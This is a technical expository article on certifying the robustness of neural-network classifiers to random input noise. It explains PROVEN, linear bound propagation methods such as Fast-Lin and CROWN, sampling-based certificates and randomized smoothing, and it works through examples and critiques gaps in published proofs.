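# Certifying the Robustness of Neural Networks to Random Input Noise

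## What does it mean for a network to be probabilistically robust around one input?

A classifier is probabilistically robust at a particular input if random noise from a stated distribution, disturbing that input, changes the classifier's answer with at most a small, stated probability. The noise may come from a sensor, rounding or preprocessing. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which Gaussian noise fooled the image classifiers LeNet and AlexNet as well as Google's Cloud Vision service. Certifying the property means putting an upper limit on the probability of a changed answer, for one network and one input, and backing that limit with a proof or a statistical test.

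A neural-network classifier takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it predicts class c at the original input x₀. For each rival class, the margin at x is the score of c minus the rival's score. The prediction at x is still c if every margin is positive, and a tie counts as a failure.

The network computes its scores by passing the input through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result, called the pre-activation. Most work on verification assumes the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative pre-activations with zero. The margin of a ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear in the input, with a kink wherever a neuron's pre-activation crosses zero.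 A large network can have an enormous number of pieces.

The box of radius r around x₀, also called an ℓ∞ ball, contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most r. A network is worst-case robust, or adversarially robust, on that box if every margin is positive at every point in it. To check this, a verifier has to find the smallest margin in the box, which is NP-hard in general, as Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) point out in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. They also object that a single failure invalidates the whole box, whether the failures are isolated or fill a large region.

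### Few failures instead of none

Probabilistic robustness relaxes worst-case robustness by allowing a small probability of failure. The perturbed input X is drawn from a chosen noise distribution, and the failure probability p is the probability that at least one margin at X is zero or negative. The network is probabilistically robust at x₀ if p ≤ ε, where ε is the user's tolerance. Setting ε to zero nearly recovers worst-case robustness. If the margins are continuous and the noise can reach every part of the box, p = 0 implies that no margin is negative anywhere in the box, though some may be zero.

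In the survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) explains that researchers who study the worst case ask whether the box contains a bad perturbation, how far the box can grow before one appears, or which perturbation does the most damage, while those who study probabilistic robustness ask how likely a random perturbation is to be bad. Zhao also offers the proportion of bad perturbations in the box as an intuition for p. This is exact only for uniform noise, since any other distribution gives some parts of the box more weight than others.

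Here the input is fixed and only the noise is random. Some authors also average over inputs, which gives a global measure. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that "probabilistic robustness" is often ambiguous because authors differ in what they treat as random.

Whether p is the right quantity to use depends on where the perturbations come from. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) compares a neural network to a wireless link, which loses an occasional message even when the hardware works, and which engineers accept if the loss rate is low. Zhao ties the worst case to security, where someone is looking for the bad point. That division seems right, because an attacker does not draw perturbations at random. A certificate of p ≤ 0.01% offers no protection against an attacker who can compute which perturbations cause the failures.

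As a running example, take a network with two inputs and a single ReLU neuron, whose margin is

g(x) = 1.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The original input is (0, 0), the radius is 1, and the noise makes x₁ and x₂ independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. At the original input the margin is 1.5. At the corner (1, 1) it is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the network is not worst-case robust. It fails exactly where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, which is a small triangle in the top right corner of the square:

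```
   1  +-----------*---+
      |             \#|
 0.5  |               *
      |               |
   0  |       o       |
      |               |
      |               |
      |               |
  -1  +---------------+
     -1       0  0.5  1
```

The triangle's corners are (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). Its two short sides have length 0.5, so its area is ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The square has area 4. The noise is uniform over the square, so p is the ratio of the two areas, 0.125 / 4 = 1/32, or 3.125%. The network is therefore probabilistically robust at a tolerance of 5% but not at 3%.

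In the same example, tolerating some failures allows a larger radius. A worst-case guarantee holds for any r below 0.75, because the largest possible sum is 2r. For uniform noise on a somewhat larger box, the triangle has short sides of 2r − 1.5, so p = (2r − 1.5)² / (8r²). This reaches 5% at r ≈ 1.10, so a user who can accept that failure rate gets a radius nearly 50% larger.

### Exact answers are counts

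The triangle's area was easy to compute because the network has one neuron and two inputs. In general, computing p exactly is a counting problem. Suppose that each coordinate can take only finitely many values, as numbers in a computer do, and that the noise is uniform over the resulting grid. Then p is the fraction of grid points at which the prediction fails. In the running example, a grid with spacing 0.01 has 201 × 201 = 40,401 points, of which 1,326 lie in the triangle, so p is 3.28%. With spacing 0.001, p is 3.14%, close to 1/32 (3.125%).

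*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) calls this ratio the violation rate. Its algorithm computes the rate exactly by using an ordinary worst-case verifier to check whether the region contains a failing point and whether it contains a passing one. If there is no failing point, none of the region counts as failing, and if there is no passing point, all of it does. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. On a small demonstration network with two inputs, it finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points, a rate of 87.7%.

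Each question is already NP-complete, and the algorithm needs to answer a great many of them. Marzari, Corsi and their co-authors prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem rather than deciding whether one exists. Their proof pairs every satisfying assignment of a logical formula with one failing input, so a fast method for counting failing inputs would also count satisfying assignments quickly. Computer scientists consider it very unlikely that such a method exists. According to their paper, the exact method is impractical even for moderately large networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the hardness result for continuous inputs, where the task is to compute the volume of the region on which a network satisfies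 a property.

So for all but small networks, people bound or estimate p instead of computing it exactly. A certificate is a statement that p ≤ ε together with the proof or test that supports it. A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and tight if its bound is close to the true p. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always answers "p is at most 1" is sound.

### Confidence, and a probability of a probability

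Methods that run the network on sampled noise can issue a false certificate, because the samples may be unrepresentative. The error chance δ is the probability that the sampling procedure does this, and 1 − δ is its confidence. The full claim is then that p ≤ ε with confidence 1 − δ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of more than 99.9% confidence that fewer than 1% of the perturbed versions of an image are adversarial, which means ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%.

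The paper's formal definition has a problem when taken literally. It calls a network probabilistically robust with probability at least 1 − δ if the probability that p lies below the tolerance is at least 1 − δ, and the formula takes this outer probability over perturbed inputs. But p is already an average over perturbed inputs, so it is a single number once the network, the input and the noise distribution are fixed. In the running example, p is 3.125%, so "p is below 5%" is true and "p is below 3%" is false. The outer probability can therefore only be 1 or 0, regardless of δ.

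The definition makes sense if the outer probability refers to the certifier's own samples, as it does in the main theorem of *PRoA*. There, 1 − δ applies to the distance between the true value and an estimate, which is random because it is computed from random samples. If the whole procedure were repeated many times with fresh samples, it would issue a false certificate in at most a fraction δ of the runs. A method with this property is statistically sound.

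Papers use the same few Greek letters for different things, which makes them harder to compare. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021), which bounds p from the spread of the network's output scores, uses δ for a correction factor.

| Quantity | Symbol | Weng and colleagues, PROVEN | Pautov and colleagues, CC-Cert | Zhang and colleagues, PRoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise radius | r | ε | range of a transformation's parameter | range of a transformation's parameter |
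| Tolerance for failure | ε | 1 − γ | ε | τ |
| Error chance of the procedure | δ | none, since nothing is sampled | no letter of its own | δ |
| Factor that divides, and so raises, the computed bound | none | none | δ, set to 0.9 | none |

In PROVEN, γ is the probability that the margin stays positive, whereas in Zhao's survey and the benchmark *PRBench* (2025) it is the radius. Some papers use δ for the radius. Instead of the tolerance ε, *BaB-prob* (2025) uses a threshold η = 1 − ε, which is the minimum probability of correct behaviour required for verification. The sign of the margin also varies. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) subtracts the score of the true class from the best rival's score, so a value of zero or more is a failure.

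### Chance in the claim and chance in the evidence

The tolerance ε is part of the claim being certified, while δ is the chance of error in the evidence for that claim. A certificate can involve either or both, so papers that all advertise "probabilistic guarantees" guarantee quite different things.

PROVEN's guarantee is about a probability, but its proof uses no sampling. Weng and colleagues start from two linear functions of the input that bound the margin from below and above everywhere in the box, and derive from them a lower limit on the probability that the margin stays positive. They describe this as certifying with "at least a 99.99% confidence", which is slightly misleading because 99.99% is the probability, under the noise, that the prediction holds. In the terms above, ε = 0.01% and δ = 0. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient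 Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also give a deterministic proof of a probabilistic guarantee. They divide the input space into safe and unsafe regions and add up the probability of each kind, which gives a guaranteed range for the probability that the input is safe.

PRoA keeps drawing perturbed inputs until it has enough evidence. Its guarantee involves both kinds of probability, because it claims that p is at most ε and allows a probability δ that the samples led to a wrong conclusion.

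PT-LiRPA, the 2025 method of Marzari and colleagues, reverses PROVEN's arrangement by making a worst-case claim about every point in the box from probabilistic evidence. It builds on a family of verifiers known as linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis, or LiRPA. Such a verifier first computes, for every neuron, an interval guaranteed to contain the neuron's pre-activation for any input in the box. Where the interval straddles zero, the verifier replaces the ReLU with one straight line above it and another below. Chaining these lines through the layers gives linear bounds on the margin. Wider intervals make the lines fit the ReLU more loosely, and the error compounds with depth.

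PT-LiRPA gets its intervals by drawing points uniformly from the box, running the network on them, and recording the smallest and largest pre-activation at each neuron. On a toy network with two hidden layers, whose true output range is −33.0 to 18.89, the standard method CROWN gives −42 to 24.3. With intervals from 10,000 sampled points, the same calculation gives −34.4 to 24.23. A sampled interval can never be wider than the true one and is usually slightly narrower, so the bounding lines may fail to enclose the ReLU for some inputs.

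How much this matters depends on which of the paper's two guarantees one relies on. The weaker one uses a classical result of Wilks on tolerance limits. With n samples, the chance that all of them miss the top fraction 1 − R of the box (ranked by pre-activation) is Rⁿ, so enough samples make it nearly certain that the recorded maximum covers at least a fraction R. The paper applies this to every neuron and concludes, with confidence ψ, that the final bound holds on at least a fraction R of the box. Its formula for n applies to only one end of an interval. Correcting it to cover both ends takes modestly more samples (93 instead of 59, for 95% coverage at 95% confidence). A positive lower bound that holds on a fraction R of the box means p ≤ 1 − R under uniform noise, so the guarantee is a probabilistic claim with statistical evidence, like PRoA's.

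Only the stronger guarantee covers every input in the box. To get it, the authors widen each interval with a correction from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. At the lower end they subtract

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − q)^(−a) − 1),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest sampled values, q is the accepted error chance for that end, and a is a number that describes the shape of the distribution's tail, estimated from the same samples. Each neuron's interval is then right with probability at least 1 − 2q, and all m intervals together with probability at least 1 − 2mq. This rests on more than sampling. The pre-activations must have a tail of a particular mathematical form, the formula for a is approximate and holds in the limit of many samples, and ReLU networks satisfy the smoothness condition only after one splits every ReLU into its two linear cases. Size hurts as well. For 10,000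 neurons and 99% overall confidence q has to be 5 × 10⁻⁷, and for small q the correction grows roughly as 1/q. The authors concede that they cannot compute in advance how many samples will give a desired precision, and suggest doubling the number until the corrections become small.

They report, with at least 99% confidence, radii up to 3.62 times those of worst-case verifiers and up to 3.31 times those of PROVEN. They also report answers on competition problems where the exact tools gave none. The comparison with PROVEN is between different kinds of claim, though. A worst-case claim is stronger than a probabilistic one, so if the evidence holds up, a larger worst-case radius would mostly show how loose PROVEN's bound is.

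Randomized smoothing belongs in yet another place, although it uses more noise than any of these. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f and build a new one from it. The new classifier's answer at x is the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ perturbs x. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least P₁ and every other class with probability at most P₂. Then the smoothed classifier's answer is the same at every point within the distance

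R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one. With σ = 0.5, P₁ = 0.99 and P₂ = 0.01, R is about 1.16. No perturbation shorter than that changes the answer, random or adversarial. The claim is a worst-case claim, and it concerns the averaged classifier. About f itself it guarantees nothing of the kind.

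The evidence here also involves chance, because nobody can compute P₁ and P₂ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples at a chosen confidence. Pautov and colleagues object that the user must then deploy the smoothed model, which is much slower because each answer takes many runs of f. Zhang and colleagues list the method among those that certify probabilistic robustness, while Zhao says that random perturbations do not make it one. Zhao is right about the final claim, but the confusion arises because an intermediate step can produce a certificate of probabilistic robustness for the original network. If f's own prediction at x is the top class, P₁ is a lower bound on 1 − p for f under Gaussian noise, and smoothing then uses that bound for a different purpose.

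### One inequality, two uses

PROVEN and the simplest sampling methods lean on the same piece of mathematics, Hoeffding's inequality, and apply it to different things. Let W₁, …, Wₙ be independent random variables, with each Wᵢ always between aᵢ and bᵢ, and let S be their sum. Then for any t > 0 the probability that S exceeds its mean by t or more is at most

exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

The same bound applies to the probability of falling below the mean by t or more. To use the inequality, we need to know nothing about the distributions except their ranges.

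Weng and colleagues bound the probability of failure by summing over the coordinates of the input. A linear function of the input gives coordinate i some weight Aᵢ, and independent noise of radius r moves that term by at most r|Aᵢ| either way. The function therefore falls t or more below its mean with probability at most exp(−t² / (2r² ΣAᵢ²)). The gain over the worst case grows with the number of coordinates. An image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If they all have the same positive weight A, the worst perturbation lowers the function by 784Ar, but the probability of a drop of even 120Ar is at most about 0.01%, because independent errors mostly cancel. The bound's weak point is the independence assumption, which fails when noise shifts neighbouring pixels together.

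A certifier can instead draw n perturbed inputs independently and sum over these samples, with Zᵢ equal to 1 if the i-th changes the prediction and 0 otherwise. Each Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1 whatever the dimension of the input, so the observed failure rate differs from p by u or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nu²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives u = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), which is about 0.0195 for 10,000 samples and δ = 0.1%. Independence no longer has to be assumed, because the certifier draws the samples and can make them independent. But as Zhang and colleagues stress, n must not depend on the sampled results. The guarantee no longer holds if the certifier keeps drawing until the estimate looks good enough, so PRoA relies on a different inequality.

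## How do linear bounds on the output give a bound on the failure probability?

The effect of random noise on a linear function is easy to analyse because the contributions of the coordinates add up. A network's margin is not linear, so PROVEN uses linear bound propagation, a worst-case technique, to compute linear lower and upper bounds on it, then derives a bound on the failure probability from the lower one. This certificate can be loose because the linear lower bound is too far below the margin or because the probability calculation is too crude.

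### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, describe a method for ReLU networks called Fast-Lin. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u for every input in the box. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, Fast-Lin encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

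u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, and the lower line runs through the origin.

In the running example z is x₁ + x₂, which ranges from −2 to 2, so the lines are 0.5z and 0.5z + 1. The margin is 1.5 minus the ReLU. To bound it from below, we have to subtract the larger quantity, which is the upper line:

g(x) ≥ 1.5 − (0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1) = 0.5 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂).

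At the corner (1, 1), the bound is −0.5, which equals the true margin. At the original input, the bound is 0.5, but the true margin is 1.5. The bound is loosest where the ReLU has its kink.

With several neurons, the choice of line depends on the sign of each neuron's weight. A ReLU that adds to the margin gets its lower line, and one that subtracts from the margin gets its upper line. Take a second small network on the same box, with margin

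1.25 + max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂).

The first ReLU has the lower bound 0.5(x₁ + x₂). The second has a pre-activation between −1.5 and 1.5, so its upper bound is 0.5(x₁ + 0.5x₂) + 0.75. The x₁ terms cancel when the second is subtracted, so the margin is at least 0.5 + 0.25x₂. This is at least 0.25 everywhere in the box, so the network is worst-case robust (its true minimum margin is 0.75). A cruder method that tracks only the range of each ReLU does not account for both neurons depending on x₁. It bounds the first ReLU below by 0 and the second above by 1.5, which gives a margin of at least −0.25 and does not prove robustness.

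For a deep network, the substitution starts at the margin and works backwards. Replacing the ReLUs of the last hidden layer with linear bounds gives a linear function of that layer's pre-activations, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Multiplying out the weights gives a linear function of those outputs, and the same step then applies to the ReLUs that produced them. At each layer, the sign of the multiplied-out weight, not of any single weight in the network, determines whether a ReLU is replaced by its upper or lower bound. The result at the input layer is a function A·x + d, where A has one weight per input coordinate and d is a constant.

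This requires the pre-activation bounds l and u for every neuron in advance. In the first layer, each pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so its interval is exact. Fast-Lin then treats each second-layer neuron as the network's output, substitutes backwards through the first layer, and computes the neuron's interval. It repeats this layer by layer, so any looseness in the early intervals loosens the linear bounds in later layers.

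A verifier can minimise a linear function over a box without searching. Let μ = A·x₀ + d be the value of the lower bound at the original input x₀. Moving coordinate i by r in the harmful direction lowers the bound by r|Aᵢ|, so the minimum is μ − r‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If this minimum is positive, no perturbation in the box changes the prediction to that rival class. Fast-Lin finds the largest such r by binary search, recomputing the bounds for each box it tries. It also improves the result by subtracting the two classes' final weights first and bounding the margin directly, instead of bounding the two scores separately.

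*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) generalises this to CROWN, which allows the upper and lower lines to have different slopes. Any line a·z with a between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, so a can be chosen separately for each neuron. The area between the line and the ReLU is smallest with a = 1 when u exceeds |l| and with a = 0 when |l| exceeds u. Choosing slopes adaptively gave certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. The same backward substitution works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the bounds.

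These methods give up some accuracy for speed. On one processor core, Fast-Lin took 156 milliseconds per image for an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, against 20.8 seconds for a method based on linear programming, and CROWN took about a minute for a network with over 10,000 neurons. But on a network with two layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0309, while the exact solver Reluplex found 0.0777. Weng and colleagues also prove a limit on fast methods when a perturbation is measured by the sum of its absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to approximate the smallest harmful perturbation to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

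### The step from a bound to a probability

PROVEN's main theorem is short. Let gᴸ and gᵁ be the linear lower and upper bounds on the margin g, and let X be the noisy input. If X is in the box and gᴸ(X) is positive, then g(X) is positive too, because it is at least as large. The event "the lower bound is positive" is therefore contained in the event "the margin is positive", and the same reasoning applies to the upper bound. For noise that never leaves the box,

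P(gᴸ(X) > 0) ≤ P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(gᵁ(X) > 0).

In PROVEN, Weng and colleagues emphasise that this does not assume that the network is even approximately linear. Earlier analyses of random noise assumed that the boundary between two classes is nearly flat around the input, which is hard to check. The theorem and its formulas are the same in the 2018 preprint and the version published at ICML 2019, which adds convolutional networks and experiments that attack the networks with random noise.

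In the running example, the lower bound is positive when x₁ + x₂ < 1, but the network is correct when x₁ + x₂ < 1.5, so PROVEN counts a larger triangle of inputs as failing than the true one. The remaining step is to compute a probability for a weighted sum of random variables, and the paper gives three ways to do this.

**Convolution.** If the coordinates of the noise are independent, the probability density of their weighted sum is the convolution of the densities of the individual terms. In the example, −0.5x₁ and −0.5x₂ are each uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and their sum has a triangular density between −1 and 1. The linear bound is positive when that sum is above −0.5, which has probability 87.5%. This is exact for the linear bound and a lower limit on the true probability of 96.875%.

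Weng and colleagues recommend convolution only when the input has few coordinates. That seems too cautious, since every density is one-dimensional and a computer can quickly convolve a few thousand of them on a fine grid. To stay sound, the certifier would have to round the grid's errors in the safe direction.

**Hoeffding's inequality.** For independent noise that stays within r of the original input in each coordinate and has its mean there, the inequality gives

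P(g(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2r²‖A‖₂²))

whenever μ is positive, where ‖A‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If μ is zero or negative, the formula offers only the trivial limit of 0. In the running example μ = 0.5, r = 1 and ‖A‖₂² = 0.5, so the success probability is at least 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22.1%. Replacing the network with a line cost about 9 percentage points, and using Hoeffding instead of the exact calculation cost another 65.

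The paper states the result for symmetric noise and lists non-symmetric noise as future work. The result doesn't need symmetry, because Hoeffding's inequality bounds the lower tail directly and uses only independence, the ranges and the mean. A remark in the published version also wrongly suggests that the result extends to correlated coordinates as long as their weighted sum is symmetric. Suppose all the weights are equal and positive, and the noise either raises all 784 pixels of an image by r or lowers them all by r, with equal probability. The weighted sum is symmetric, but half the time it falls by r‖A‖₁, the largest possible drop. Hoeffding's formula would give a probability of at most about 0.002% for a drop even a sixth as large.

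**The Gaussian formula.** If X follows a multivariate normal distribution with mean x₀ and covariance matrix Σ, any linear function of X is also normal. The lower bound has mean μ and variance σ_L² = AΣAᵀ, so

P(gᴸ(X) > 0) = Φ(μ/σ_L),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. No independence is needed here, because Σ can describe any correlation between coordinates. The formula is exact for the linear function, but Gaussian noise is unbounded, and the linear function is a valid bound only inside the box. More on this below.

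The upper bound gᵁ could in principle show that a network fails to meet the user's tolerance. With Fast-Lin's parallel lines, gᵁ in the running example is 1.5 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂). This is positive everywhere in the box, so it gives only the trivial limit of 100% on the success probability. CROWN can choose slope 1 for the lower line of the ReLU, which changes gᵁ to 1.5 − (x₁ + x₂) and lowers the limit to 96.875%. Convolution then places the true success probability between 87.5% and 96.875%. Hoeffding's inequality can never show that a network fails the tolerance, because it gives an upper limit below 100% only if gᵁ is negative at the original input. At that input, gᵁ is at least as large as the margin, which is positive because the network predicts the right class there.

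### Several rival classes

The theorem concerns one rival class at a time, while the prediction holds only if every margin is positive. To combine the results one can use the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the certificate for rival t shows that its margin fails with probability at most pₜ, then

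p ≤ Σ pₜ.

Weng and colleagues do not discuss this step, which affects how to read their percentages. A handwritten-digit classifier has nine rival classes, so if each margin is positive with probability at least 99.99%, the prediction is only guaranteed to hold with probability 99.91%. For TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the guarantee falls to about 98% with the same per-class probability.

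The correction is cheap if the certifier makes it in advance. With a tolerance ε shared equally among k rivals, each margin may fail with probability ε/k, and Hoeffding's condition becomes

μ ≥ r‖A‖₂ √(2 ln(k/ε)).

At ε = 0.01%, the square root is 4.29 for one rival, 4.78 for nine and 5.39 for 199. Going from one rival to 199 raises the required μ by about a quarter.

### What the tolerance should buy

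The worst-case verifier requires μ > r‖A‖₁. PROVEN with Hoeffding's inequality requires μ ≥ 4.29 r‖A‖₂ for a success probability of 99.99% against one rival. The difference between these conditions depends on how the network spreads its weights over the input. For n equal weights, ‖A‖₁ is √n times ‖A‖₂. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with equal weights the ratio is √784 = 28. If μ and A stay the same, PROVEN's condition then allows a radius 28/4.29, or about 6.5, times as large.

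For small inputs, the probabilistic condition is harder to meet than the worst-case one, although it supports a weaker claim. This happens when the input has 18 or fewer coordinates, or when all the weight is on 18 or fewer of them, because ‖A‖₁ is never more than √n ‖A‖₂. The running example shows this even at a tolerance of 5%. The linear bounds certify worst-case robustness up to r = 0.75, while PROVEN reaches only 0.55 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.89 with exact evaluation, against a true radius of 1.10. A worst-case certificate also proves that p = 0 for any noise in the box, so it makes sense to check both conditions and keep the better result.

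Hoeffding's inequality is also loose for uniform noise because it must hold for every distribution with the given range and mean, including one that moves each coordinate by exactly +r or −r with equal probability. That noise has a standard deviation of r per coordinate, compared with r/√3 for uniform noise. With many coordinates of similar weight, the sum is nearly normal, and reaching 99.99% actually requires about μ ≥ 3.72 r‖A‖₂ for the ±r noise and μ ≥ 2.15 r‖A‖₂ for uniform noise. Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires a μ about twice as large as necessary for uniform noise, although it is close to the best possible for ±r noise.

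### What it bought in experiments

Weng and colleagues measured how much the certified radius grew when they replaced a worst-case guarantee with a 99.99% guarantee. The networks were fully connected and classified either MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs in ten classes. In the table, 2×[20] means two layers with 20 neurons each. Each figure is an average over ten test images.

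| Network | Fast-Lin, worst case | PROVEN on Fast-Lin | Gain | CROWN, worst case | PROVEN on CROWN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[20] | 0.02722 | 0.04394 | 61.4% | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 78.9% |
| MNIST 3×[20] | 0.02127 | 0.02694 | 26.7% | 0.02236 | 0.03828 | 71.2% |
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.02904 | 0.03572 | 23.0% | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 76.1% |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 0.02082 | 0.02253 | 8.2% | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 47.1% |
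| MNIST 4×[1024] | 0.00796 | 0.00813 | 2.1% | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR 5×[2048] | 0.00183 | 0.00186 | 1.6% | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR 7×[1024] | 0.00189 | 0.00192 | 1.6% | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% |

Ten images is a small sample, but over 100 random draws of ten images, the average gain for MNIST 3×[1024] was 44.75%, with a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point.

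The gains fall far short of a factor of 6.5, and they shrink with depth. In *BaB-prob*'s re-test, a re-implemented PROVEN also verified fewer cases as the networks got deeper. The choice of lines matters more for random noise than in the worst case. On MNIST 2×[1024], replacing Fast-Lin's lines with CROWN's raises the worst-case radius by 9% but the 99.99% radius by 56%.

The gains vary more for convolutional networks, which appear only in the published version. Their linear bounds come from CNN-Cert, which extends the same technique to convolutional layers. The largest gain was 3.5-fold, from 0.0375 to 0.1311, on a two-layer MNIST network with the arctan activation function. The same architecture with ReLUs gained 1.4-fold. A seven-layer TinyImageNet network gained less than 2%, from 0.07245 to 0.07367.

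In PROVEN's formula, r is both the range of the noise and the size of the box on which the linear bounds hold. But in the paper's description of its experiments, the range of the noise is the worst-case radius. The worst-case certificate already guarantees that noise this small cannot change the prediction, so a 99.99% guarantee would add nothing. The gains in the table are meaningful only if the noise fills the larger box, as the formula requires.

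### Why the gains are small

The factor of 6.5 assumed that the linear bounds stay fixed while r grows. They do not, because a larger box means wider pre-activation intervals, more neurons whose interval straddles zero, and lines that fit the ReLU less well. In the running example, a box of radius r gives the lower bound

(1.5 − r) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂),

so μ = 1.5 − r. The true margin at the original input is 1.5 whatever the size of the box, but the bound's value there falls steadily and reaches zero at r = 1.5. From that point on Hoeffding's formula certifies nothing, although the network still classifies 87.5% of uniformly perturbed inputs correctly.

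PROVEN's results for different success probabilities suggest that this is what limits it on large networks. On CIFAR 5×[2048], lowering the required success probability from 99.99% to 5% reduces the μ required by Hoeffding's formula from 4.29 r‖A‖₂ to 0.32 r‖A‖₂, but the certified radius grows only from 0.00264 to 0.00265.

A sharper probability calculation would not help either. Beyond the 5% radius, μ is less than 0.32 r‖A‖₂, which for uniform noise is roughly half a standard deviation of the linear bound. If the sum is close to normal, even an exact calculation there would certify a success probability of only about 71%. The authors hypothesize that depth has its effect because "linear bounds become looser and variance also increases". Their figures suggest that the looser bounds matter more. If the obstacle were the spread of an otherwise stable linear function, lowering the requirement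 from 99.99% to 5% should have enlarged the radius a good deal, as it does on some shallow networks with smooth activations. For the two-layer arctan network, the radius is 0.131 at 99.99% and 0.230 at 5%.

We can't measure how far PROVEN's radii fall short of the true ones without exact failure probabilities, but the Reluplex results give some indication. On the MNIST 2×[20] network, one of those released with Fast-Lin and CROWN, PROVEN certified a radius of 0.0491 at 99.99%, while Reluplex found an average exact worst-case radius of 0.0777. The test images differ, and the Reluplex figure is for one randomly chosen rival class per image, but the comparison is probably fair because Fast-Lin's averages on the two sets of images are close (0.0272 and 0.0309). PROVEN therefore allows for a 0.01% failure rate at a radius where, for a typical image, nothing fails. So far, the probabilistic method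 has recovered only part of the radius lost to the linear bounds.

Attacks with random noise suggest that the certified radius is also conservative for a larger network, CIFAR 5×[2048]. In a test of 100 images with uniform noise at a radius of 0.020, more than seven times the certified radius of 0.00264, at least one sample changed the prediction for 13% of the images. The test used at most 300,000 samples, but the paper does not make clear how many each image received, so the result does not show that the other 87% meet a tolerance of 0.01%. The rates are also rough, since on several MNIST networks they fall as the noise grows. But it seems likely that the true radius is several times larger than 0.00264 for most images.

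Noise of exactly ±r was usually more damaging than uniform noise. At a radius of 0.25, it fooled a two-layer ReLU network on 72% of MNIST images, compared with 25% for uniform noise. Hoeffding's formula gives the same certificate for both, so the certificate must be loose for at least one of them.

### The gap in the Gaussian case

PROVEN's theorem applies only when the noise stays in the box, and Gaussian noise sometimes leaves it. Weng and colleagues notice this and limit the standard deviation σ of each coordinate to r/3, so that 99.7% of the noise lies within the box. That percentage is correct for a single coordinate, but the linear bound can fail if any coordinate leaves its interval. If 784 coordinates are independent, they all stay inside with probability 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12%. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR image, the probability is about 0.025%, so the noisy image is almost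 never in the region where the proof applies.

Correlation between coordinates can raise these figures, but not to 99.99%. Even if all coordinates moved together, the noise would leave the box with probability 0.27%, which is 27 times the failure probability that a 99.99% guarantee allows. The paper's argument therefore does not establish its Gaussian certificates, though they may still be true, since a network may well classify inputs outside the box correctly.

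To repair the argument, one has to count every exit from the box as a failure. The margin is positive whenever X is in the box and gᴸ(X) > 0, so

P(g(X) > 0) ≥ Φ(μ/σ_L) − P(X leaves the box).

By the union bound, zero-mean Gaussian noise with n coordinates of standard deviation σ leaves the box [−r, r]ⁿ with probability at most 2n(1 − Φ(r/σ)), whether or not the coordinates are correlated. *BaB-prob* handles unbounded noise similarly, computing its bounds on a region that contains the noise with a chosen high probability. A certifier that does this must add the probability that the noise falls outside the region to its upper bound on the failure probability p.

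For the repaired formula to reach 99.99%, we can split the allowed 0.01% failure probability evenly, with 0.005% for leaving the box and 0.005% for the linear bound. The box then has to extend to 5.4σ instead of 3σ with 784 coordinates, and to about 5.65σ with 3,072. The condition on the linear bound hardly changes, since μ has to be 3.89 standard deviations above zero instead of 3.72. But the verifier must compute its linear bounds on a box 1.8 times as wide, so a box of a given size allows a σ about 45% smaller than the 3σ rule suggests.

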